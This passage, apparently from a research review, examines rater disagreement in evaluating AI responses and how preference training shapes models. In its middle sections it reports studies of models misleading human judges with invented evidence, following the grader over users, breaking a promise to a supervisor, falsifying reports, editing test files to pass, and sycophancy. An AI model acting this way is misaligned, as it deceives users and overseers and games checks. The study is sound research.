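To separate the causes of disagreement, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven people which of two responses was better overall and, separately, which was clearer, more detailed, more correct and so on. They rated 21 pairs, chosen because automated judges had disagreed about them. On average, two people chose the same overall winner 58 percent of the time but agreed on the individual qualities 93 percent of the time.

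Automated judges showed a similar pattern. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 rated one plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently rated the other more insightful. Cao and colleagues conclude that judges detect much the same differences but weight them differently.

Judges could still weight qualities differently because they picture different requesters. Someone who imagines a beginner will probably value specific instructions, while someone who imagines an experienced athlete may want insight. A study could test this by telling the judges who was asking and checking whether their weights converged. Some of the disagreement probably also comes from judges' mistakes, because judges who chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64 percent of the time.

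A related task offers more direct evidence that raters fill in missing context. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), people decided how two passages were connected, for example by cause or by order in time. They saw only a sentence or two on either side, and their labels could depend on the wider context they assumed. The researchers attributed only 11 percent of the cases they examined to error.

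*ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxic online comments, had annotators review the labels that differed and explain why. Annotators had originally given identical answers for 34 to 82 percent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted some different answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72 percent on every question. This method would also work for AI responses, where raters could explain which requester they had pictured.

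### Strict and lenient raters

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers rate 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. About five crowdworkers rated each conversation on 18 qualities, such as accuracy, usefulness and rapport. The raters had to take the point of view of the person looking for a film.

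The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the conversations:

D/(D + E),

where D is the variance between conversations and E is all other variance. A value of 1 means that everyone gives a conversation the same score, and 0 means that the ratings don't distinguish the conversations at all. The result was 0 for 17 of the 18 qualities.

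Müller and colleagues then used a model that splits E into R, the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and N, the remaining noise. The reliability of a single rating, now D/(D + R + N), ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. They conclude that differences in strictness had hidden the agreement between raters.

That explanation doesn't fit the formulas, because both count strictness as unwanted variation. If D = 3, R = 2 and N = 5, then E = 7 and both formulas give 3/10. A formula that excluded strictness would be D/(D + N), which gives 3/8. Since the conversations went to raters at random, the two methods should produce similar results, as they did for transparency (0.22 in both). Krippendorff's alpha, which also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, was between 0.14 and 0.28, close to the second set of results.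 The zeros therefore probably come from a problem in fitting the first model, and we can't tell from the study how much of the disagreement was due to strictness.

In the second set of results, a single outsider's rating contained only a little information about the conversation, and averaging about five ratings raised the reliability to between 0.41 and 0.69. The film seekers gave no ratings, so the results don't show whether the average matched what they thought. The outsiders' ratings of accuracy, satisfaction, trust and several other qualities also rose and fell together, which suggests that the outsiders were mostly reporting one general impression.

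The effect of the individual rater is clearer in *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), where three people rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Differences between the people's average scores accounted for 22 percent of the total variation, and differences between the models for 0.7 percent. Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last depending on which of the three people the researchers left out. Strictness alone can't change the ranking when everyone rates every model, because a strict rater lowers all the scores equally. The raters must also have differed in taste or made random errors, and the models' scores were close enough for small differences to reorder them.

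### Guessing what a user would like

Comparing two responses removes differences in how strictly raters score, but outsiders still disagree. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) simulated users with different personalities who wanted to book hotels and restaurants. Two people read each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system they thought the user would find more satisfying, or answered "about the same".

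The two people agreed with each other 47.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.19), while people and automated judges agreed 59.0 percent of the time (kappa 0.34). Part of the difference comes from ties. People declared a tie in 22 percent of their ratings, and the two judges did so in 0.6 and 7.4 percent of the pairs. Without ties, people agreed with each other 65.1 percent of the time and with the judges 76.3 percent of the time.

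People agreed more with a model than with each other, as we would expect if the model's judgments are less noisy than theirs. Suppose each pair has a choice that most people would lean toward, and all errors are independent. Two people who each make that choice 77 percent of the time will agree on about 65 percent of pairs (0.77² + 0.23²). To agree with such people 76 percent of the time, the model would have to make the popular choice about 98 percent of the time.

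However, the user may not prefer the popular choice. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues had no real users to ask, so the judge may only have predicted how outsiders imagine a satisfied user. In Numaya and colleagues' study of chatbot style, GPT-4o's scores tracked outsiders' liking better than users' own. The agreement figures can't show whether raters disagreed because they pictured the user differently, had different tastes or read carelessly.

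### Can disagreement reveal that a request needs context?

If missing context causes disagreement, developers could look for requests that divide raters and ask those requesters for more information. They might be able to find these requests without human raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people.

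But raters disagree for many reasons, so most of the requests that divide them may not lack context. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. Only 8 caused disagreement because they were underspecified. Another 21 divided opinion about whether the model should comply or refuse, and asking the requester to clarify wouldn't necessarily settle that.

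Looking for disagreement also misses many requests that need context. Suppose each rater has a 5 percent chance of picturing a coffee drinker with high blood pressure. Three raters will all picture the same kind of person 86 percent of the time (0.95³ + 0.05³), and will usually agree that the warm response is better. The rarer the requester's problem, the less likely it is to make raters disagree.

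A better test is to give raters the context and see whether their disagreement disappears. When Malaviya and colleagues did this with invented context, agreement among people rose only slightly, so much of the disagreement probably had other causes. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), retraining may help if annotators ignored the instructions, but if the material doesn't contain enough information to decide, someone has to change it or leave it out.

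### What majority votes and discarded pairs lose

Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Suppose 40 percent of raters think of blood pressure and prefer the plain warning about coffee. With three raters, the warning wins the vote 35 percent of the time, and with 25 raters only 15 percent. Adding raters makes the label more stable but makes the minority's concern less likely to appear in the data.

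Researchers also commonly discard pairs that divide raters. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive requests from benchmarks for automated judges. This makes sense for measuring general ability, because a benchmark shouldn't penalise a model for choosing one of two reasonable answers. But it also removes some of the requests for which the best response is to ask what the user wants. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) notes that many benchmarks used to test judges contain only pairs with a majority winner or questions with a correct answer, so a judge can do well on them and still handle divided cases badly.

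In the three benchmarks studied in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), people reached only partial consensus on 29 to 60 percent of the items and low consensus on another 3 to 50 percent.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. They compared ways of choosing among five automated judges of toxic comments, and the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen by their method.

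*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that in 18.6 percent of cases, removing people who rated similar requests inconsistently reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher. This may be partly a result of how the researchers measured consistency. Someone who gives every dangerous request 100 is perfectly consistent, so filtering for consistency may also select stricter raters.

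### Disagreements that a stated goal would not settle

Some disagreement reflects lasting differences in values, and knowing the requester's intent might not remove it. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators labelled online posts as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words they based their choice on. Some pairs of annotators highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels, so they probably noticed the same evidence and disagreed about how serious it was.

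*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for this view. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health, using the same detailed scale after a 90-minute training session. The intraclass correlation was between 0.09 and 0.30 on all eight qualities they rated. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention disorders, for which guidelines are less prescriptive.

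In interviews, one psychiatrist described looking first for anything that could hurt someone, another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third emphasised cultural context. They differed most on whether a response was clear about the limits of AI. The third psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the responses a 2 out of 5 on this because they included no explicit reminder that they came from an AI and not a professional. The first was satisfied if a response recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 96 percent of the responses that the first gave a 4.

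Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a standard that none of the experts holds. A more precise scale could include a rule on whether the reminder is necessary, but someone would first have to decide that, and knowing the user's goal may not be enough to do so.

However, missing context may partly explain even this disagreement. The third psychiatrist justified the strict standard by saying that evaluators don't know how isolated users are, whom they might consult or what they will do next, and that all of this affects the risk. With that information, the same psychiatrist might have accepted some responses without the reminder. The study didn't test this, because all three psychiatrists saw only the message and the response.

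## What does training on such ratings do to a model?

Ratings that slightly favor polish can change a model a great deal, because training raises whichever rewarded quality is easiest to raise. Researchers have measured three effects that might follow: models answer without asking what the user meant, they win approval for wrong answers, and they follow the grader's preferences even when users or developers want something else. Poor rating of any kind could cause all three, and none of the studies below isolated the effect of raters not knowing the requester's goal. That would require training two copies of a model on ratings of the same responses, one on ratings from people who knew the goal and the other on ratings from people who didn't.

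### From a tilted rating to a changed model

A reward model learns whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones, whether or not it matters to the requester. Developers then train the assistant to earn a high reward while staying fairly close to its starting behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write this goal as maximising

average reward − (1/β) × KL,

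where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's responses have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how hard training pushes. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its reward.

Under this formula, a mild preference among raters can nearly eliminate a behavior. Suppose the starting model asks a clarifying question in 10 percent of its responses, and raters prefer a direct answer 60 percent of the time. The reward for asking is then lower by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training cuts the share of responses that ask a question to 6.9 percent at β = 1, 1.4 percent at β = 5 and 0.2 percent at β = 10.

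Under the same formula, polish can overtake fit. In the second section's example, an informed rater gave fit a weight of 1 and polish a weight of 0.5, while a rater who didn't know the goal gave fit a weight of only 0.25. Suppose two reward models learn these weights exactly, one from each kind of rater. Suppose also that fit and polish are independent and normally distributed across the starting model's responses, with variances of 1 and 4. Polish varies more because a model can add headings or a warm opening to almost any response, whereas better fit requires the right content.

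Training then raises the average of each quality by β × its weight × its variance. With uninformed raters, polish rises by 2β and fit by 0.25β, so polish rises eight times as much as fit although its weight is twice as large. Even with informed raters, who care more about fit, polish rises twice as much. If the variances were swapped, training with the uninformed raters' reward model would raise fit twice as much as polish.

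More polish can help the requester, but past some point it gets in the way. Suppose a response's real value is F + 0.5P − 0.1P², where F is its fit and P is its polish, both measured from the starting average. The reward models learned a linear function from ordinary responses, so they leave out the −0.1P² term.

| β | Gain in fit (uninformed raters) | Gain in polish (uninformed raters) | Gain in reward (uninformed raters) | Gain in real value (uninformed raters) | Gain in real value (informed raters) |
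|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.13 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 6 | 3.19 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 4.25 | −1.4 | 1.6 |

With uninformed raters, the reward keeps rising, but the real value peaks at about 0.98 and drops below its starting level once β passes 3.1. With informed raters, the real value peaks at 2.5 and drops below its starting level only after β = 5. Not knowing the goal makes the peak lower and the fall earlier, but the fall comes from the reward model's error about large amounts of polish, which informed raters don't prevent.

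Real training follows a similar curve. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which true quality rose and then fell as training optimised harder for a learned reward. Where it peaked depended on the size of the reward model, the amount of preference data and the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Checking a reward model on common responses may not reveal its errors on rare ones. In a numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model usually writes one of two responses, which the reward model ranks correctly. It writes a third response 2 percent of the time. The third is the least acceptable but earns the highest reward, so training makes the model write it more often.

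Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Under light training pressure, sycophancy increases if agreeing responses receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones. In their computational experiments, such gaps were common, and behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. But training can only amplify a bias already in the reward, and it has little effect if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. The bias here is a preference for agreement, which raters could have even if they knew exactly what the user needed.

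### Answering without asking

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied three things people do to make sure they understand each other: asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question and acknowledging what they heard. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and persuasion. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote its own message from the conversation up to that point. In the emotional support conversations, the human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28 percent of their messages and a clarifying question in 3 percent. GPT-3.5 asked a follow-up question in 11 percent of its messages and a clarifying question in 0 percent.

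To find out whether preference training was responsible, they trained the open model Mistral 7B in two stages, first to imitate example conversations and then on UltraFeedback, a collection of machine-generated preferences. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. As this stage went on, the model agreed less with human supporters about when to use each of the three acts. The correlations between agreement and training steps ranged from −0.70 to −0.89.

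After preference training, follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 percent of the model's messages, but clarifying questions rose from 0.5 to 0.9 percent and acknowledgements from 12 to 19 percent. The rise in clarifying questions is small enough to be chance. In a set of Llama models, these three acts became 12 percent less frequent on average after DPO on human preferences, and agreement with people fell by 43 percent.

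A bias against questions in the preference data could explain part of this. In UltraFeedback, 13.8 percent of the preferred responses contained questions, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that people judging a single exchange favour immediately relevant responses.

That explanation can hold even when the rater knows the goal. A clarifying question is useful only once the user has answered it, so a requester who rates the response straight away may also prefer an answer, as those in Anthropic's early data did. Not knowing the goal could strengthen this preference, because a rater who pictures a typical requester sees nothing to ask about, but Shaikh and colleagues didn't test this.

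Recent models still often guess when a question is missing information. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became a question about "this chief". On the incomplete questions, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 34 percent of the time, with little variation between models. When they answered, they were wrong 52 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent on the complete questions. Only 6 percent of these answers stated what the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

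The models had instructions to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged clarifying questions. Of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, 73 percent contained no hedge, about the same share as for complete questions. A user or rater would have had trouble telling from the wording that the model had guessed.

Models can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking what was meant. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones, though they also mislabelled many clear ones. When asked to answer the same questions, even the models that sought clarification most did so only about 5 percent of the time. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers,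 but they didn't compare models before and after such training.

Agents ask more questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent. GPT-5.2 still succeeded less often, in 3 percent of sessions compared with 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *LHAW* (2026) found that when GPT-5.2 asked questions, it asked for more than it needed in 38 percent of trials, while Gemini models tended to ask for too little. On ambiguous programming tasks, *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions than the task required, and that letting them reason first didn't make them ask more.

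Developers can also train a model to ask rather than guess. Anthropic states in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Training on preferences therefore doesn't make a habit of guessing inevitable, because the habit depends on what developers choose to reward.

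### Approval without correctness

In the best-known experiment on approval, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks with known right answers (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

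For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed each problem's two easiest tests.

Thirty-five people hired through Upwork then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

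| Task and reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. In one case, the trained programming model's solution passed every test the human judge wrote but only 27 percent of the full test set, compared with 58 percent for the untrained model's solution. People spent as long on the trained model's answers as on the untrained model's, so they hadn't become careless.

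Everyone knew that the goal was a correct answer or a working program, so these results can't be explained by judges not knowing what the requester wanted. The judges lacked the time, and perhaps the skill, to check the outputs.

A later review disputes how much the experiment shows about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading task and found that neither reward model received the passage. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens, which in about 87 percent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer. It couldn't learn to be right, and the reward models couldn't reward it for being right, so it could only learn to sound convincing. The original researchers told them that limiting the reward model's input was deliberate, but the original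 paper doesn't mention it.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training (guessing would score 50). When they kept the newer model but hid the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

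They repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human judges, so they haven't shown that people would no longer accept wrong answers. They also found that the programming task had shortened problem descriptions in roughly a third of cases, but they didn't rerun that task. They accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The failed replication may be more relevant to missing context than the original experiment. A reward model that couldn't see the passage was like a rater without context, and training against it didn't make the model more accurate. But the hidden context was the evidence for an answer, and the researchers restored it to both the model and the grader. An assistant whose user never mentions high blood pressure would still lack that fact, even if its grader knew it.

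### Following the grader instead of the user

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. This is hard to detect, because a model that serves the grader behaves just like one that serves the user whenever the same response satisfies both. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed.

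The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy writes in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behavior to imitate. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it mostly identified the right one.

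Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other parties, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to any stated preference. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

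In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when it believed the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

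The late version already broke the promise nearly 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. Documents saying that the grader valued honesty made it honest, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

These results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the versions tested are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although that is less likely to explain the difference between early and late versions.

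The experiment also doesn't show that this behaviour arises because graders don't know the user's goal. The researchers didn't compare graders that knew the goal with graders that didn't, and the late model often disregarded a wish it had learned about from the documents. The finding matters for uninformed ratings because such a model would have no incentive to take the user's circumstances into account if it recognised that its grader couldn't see them, even when the model could infer them.

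### Where training on ratings helps

Training on outsiders' preferences has also made models much more useful. OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to the original GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. These contractors were outsiders too, so their judgments could have the same gaps as the training data. But in Anthropic's early work, the requesters themselves preferred the models trained on ratings. Chandna and colleagues' gain in accuracy is further evidence, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the responses.

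These gains are consistent with the two-feature example, in which even uninformed ratings benefit the requester at first. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, which a rater can see without knowing why someone asked. A bias toward polish matters more once the models being compared all roughly follow the request. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew came from further training of an already popular assistant.

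For some tasks, developers can replace raters' opinions with checks, such as running a program or verifying a proof. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours the wrong responses, the check is badly specified, whereas a reward learned from preferences may do so because it accurately reflects what raters like. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

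A model can learn to exploit a check, as it can other graders. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original.

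Automatic tests can also leave out the requester's goal. Suppose someone wants to call their newest customers first and asks for a program that sorts customer records by date. A test that accepts either order will pass a program that puts the oldest first, so training on that test doesn't reward the model for asking which order the person wanted.

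## How can the requester's intent be brought into the rating?

The most direct way to bring intent into a rating is to ask the requester. The person with the customer records could have answered "newest first". But asking takes up the requester's time, and people can't always say what they want. Developers can also look at what requesters do with a response, score responses against several possible intents, or have a model supply the missing context. All of these approaches have had some success, mostly in experiments with simulated requesters. None of those experiments measured whether raters then relied less on polish, so the evidence for the methods is that they led to better predictions and better outcomes.

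### Asking before the response arrives

Requesters can write down what they need before they see any responses, so that a well-written response can't change the standard. An outside rater or automated judge then reads this statement alongside the responses or uses it as a checklist. Even one sentence can help, as it did for crowdworkers who rated film recommendations in a study by Siro and colleagues.

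Written statements leave things out, however, and sometimes misstate what the writer wants. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared them with short interviews in a study of 388 people. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, answering open-ended or yes-or-no questions, or accepting or rejecting examples. GPT-4 then acted, in effect, as an automated judge. Using only the paragraph or interview, it predicted the person's verdicts on new cases, which the person judged independently. The cases were articles the person might want to read, situations in which someone steals a loaf of bread, and email addresses that a website might accept.

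Interviews usually led to better predictions than written paragraphs did. Those with yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although with 20 to 30 people per group, the advantage on the moral questions could be due to chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

For email addresses, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. The difference may be chance, but some participants wrote rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A rater who relied on that rule would have marked down an address the person accepted. Concrete examples reveal such gaps, so it makes sense to show requesters a few before settling the criteria.

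Questions could also give people preferences they didn't have before. Li and colleagues compared the verdicts of people who had answered questions with those of people who had written paragraphs and found no sign of this.

Spending five minutes answering questions is reasonable for someone setting up a filter that will sort thousands of articles, but it is a lot to ask of someone who wants to know whether coffee is good for them.

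### Can models find out what people want?

Answers help only if the model asks the right questions. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, using simulated users who revealed their hidden preferences only when asked. In the question-answering part of the test, the assistant could ask up to ten questions, one at a time. After each reply, the assistant wrote a full response, and GPT-4o checked whether it satisfied every preference.

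Success varied widely by subject. When users had three hidden preferences, all four assistants succeeded about 90 percent of the time on medical questions, but at best about half the time on shopping. The order of the questions also mattered. One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then restaurant type, then dietary restrictions, so it learned that the user avoided spicy food from its third question. Qwen2.5-7B followed up on regional dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about diet until its fifth question.

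The most common errors were losing track of a discovered preference later in the conversation and applying it only in part.

These success rates are probably somewhat high because the assistant had up to ten attempts in each conversation. The conversation ended as soon as a response passed, so the assistant never had to decide whether it had asked enough. But all four assistants were small models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

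In a variation on the test, the assistant showed the user a draft summary with each question, and the user could comment on the draft instead of answering. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patent summaries rose from 64 to 100 percent. Tsaknakis and colleagues consider this setup unrealistic because real users rarely stay so engaged or know their preferences so well. Still, objecting to a draft may be easier than describing a good response in advance. The drawback is that the requester sees a polished text before committing to a standard.

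*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) used planning puzzles, in which the list of goals is exact. In one type, a robot rearranges blocks, and the user has mentioned only some of the positions they want. The model received the stated goals, the plan the user expected the robot to follow, and the user's mistaken picture of the starting position. It had to list every goal, including the unstated ones.

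No model asked a question unprompted, which isn't surprising, since the prompt asked directly for the list. The researchers then told the models to write questions first, and another model, which knew all the goals, answered on the user's behalf. The table shows how two models did on two types of puzzle.

| Model and puzzle | Lists fully correct, without questions | Lists fully correct, with questions | Lists with a false goal, without questions | Lists with a false goal, with questions |
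|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, blocks | 19% | 27% | 25% | 38% |
| Gemma-4-26B, rovers | 22% | 21% | 22% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, rovers | 52% | 37% | 5% | 34% |

Questions greatly helped Gemma with the blocks but seem to have hurt Qwen with the rovers. Qwen's fall from 52 to 37 percent could be due to chance, because it attempted only about 65 rover puzzles in each condition, though a second wording of the prompt gave a similar drop. The rise in false goals is too large to be due to chance.

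The model that played the user probably caused some of this. It sometimes gave wrong information, such as presenting the incomplete list of goals as complete. At other times it listed every goal, which left nothing to work out. The results therefore depend on the simulated user's behavior as well as the value of asking. Real requesters can also give misleading answers, but would do so in different ways.

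### Learning from edits

Requesters often reveal what they wanted after seeing a response. Their next message may contain a complaint and, as described earlier, judges who don't see the complaint often overlook a later fix. But a requester who gives up may never complain.

A user's edits are another source of evidence of their intent. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), a user corrects a draft, and a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the corrections, such as "bullet points, brief". The system stores this description with the document. When a similar document arrives, the system retrieves the stored descriptions and follows them, without asking the user any questions.

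GPT-4 played a user who edited 200 summaries and 200 emails and wanted a different style for each type of document. The measure of editing was the number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced. Compared with a system that learned nothing, the best versions of the method reduced editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. Matching the preference to the situation was essential, because a system that inferred one preference from all the past edits and applied it everywhere led to 20 percent more editing of summaries than learning nothing.

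Less editing doesn't prove that the system understood the user. In the version that did best on emails, the inferred description was closest to the user's true preference only 36 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four types of email. The four preferences overlapped, so a partly wrong description could still save work.

A developer could give these descriptions to a rater as a statement of intent, but Gao and colleagues didn't try this. Their measure would also need care, because it gives most weight to style. Turning three paragraphs into bullet points changes many tokens, but restoring a missing condition to a database command that would otherwise delete every account changes only a few. The hidden preferences in the experiment were mostly about tone and format, so the results don't show whether edits can reveal what a text is for.

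### Rating after the outcome

A person who rates a chatbot straight after the conversation is partly rating a prediction, such as whether the television they have just chosen will suit them. The chatbot's own words shape that prediction, so training can raise the rating by making customers more hopeful without making the advice any better. Liang and colleagues, whose simulated shop appeared in the first section, propose that raters learn the outcome before they rate. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and it would expose real people to bad advice, so their method simulates the outcomes:

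1. A language model plays a customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three products.
2. The customer reasons about the conversation and chooses one of the products or none.
3. A model works out the consequences, such as whether the chosen television really has an 8K screen.
4. The customer learns the result, looks back at two such experiences and picks the better one.
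5. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices.

In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes. It supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot claimed. If the chatbot describes a 4K television as 8K, the customer may buy it, but the simulation still shows a 4K screen, so the false claim doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. Even an inaccurate simulator can therefore help, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making false claims. To test this, the researchers had Llama 2 7B, the small model they were training, simulate the outcomes as well. On the outcome score from the first section, which runs from −1 to 1, the trained chatbot averaged 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large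 simulator and −0.71 when it learned from immediate ratings.

The paper also contains a proof that ratings become more accurate as the rater sees further ahead. Suppose each later step is worth between a minimum of m and a maximum of M to the user, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. If a rater has seen N steps, their estimate of the difference between two chatbots is wrong by at most

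γ^(N+1) × (M − m)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and steps worth between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 3.1 for N = 10 and about 0.4 for N = 30. The proof assumes that the rater sees what would really happen, so it doesn't cover simulator errors.

Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots, both based on Llama 3 8B, with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, chose which questions to ask the chatbot, read its prepared replies and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

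| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that, before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one served customers far worse. A developer who compared the two in the usual way would have had no reason to choose the better one.

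The benefit extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, the original model's average accuracy was 0.44. It was 0.43 after training on immediate ratings in the shop and 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes.

Still, the method mainly helps a rater who can't check the result, and does less for one who doesn't know the goal. The simulated customers knew their requirement throughout, and the simulator also had to know it to report the relevant fact. For the coffee question, the simulator could show the effect of following the warm response only if it knew that the requester has high blood pressure.

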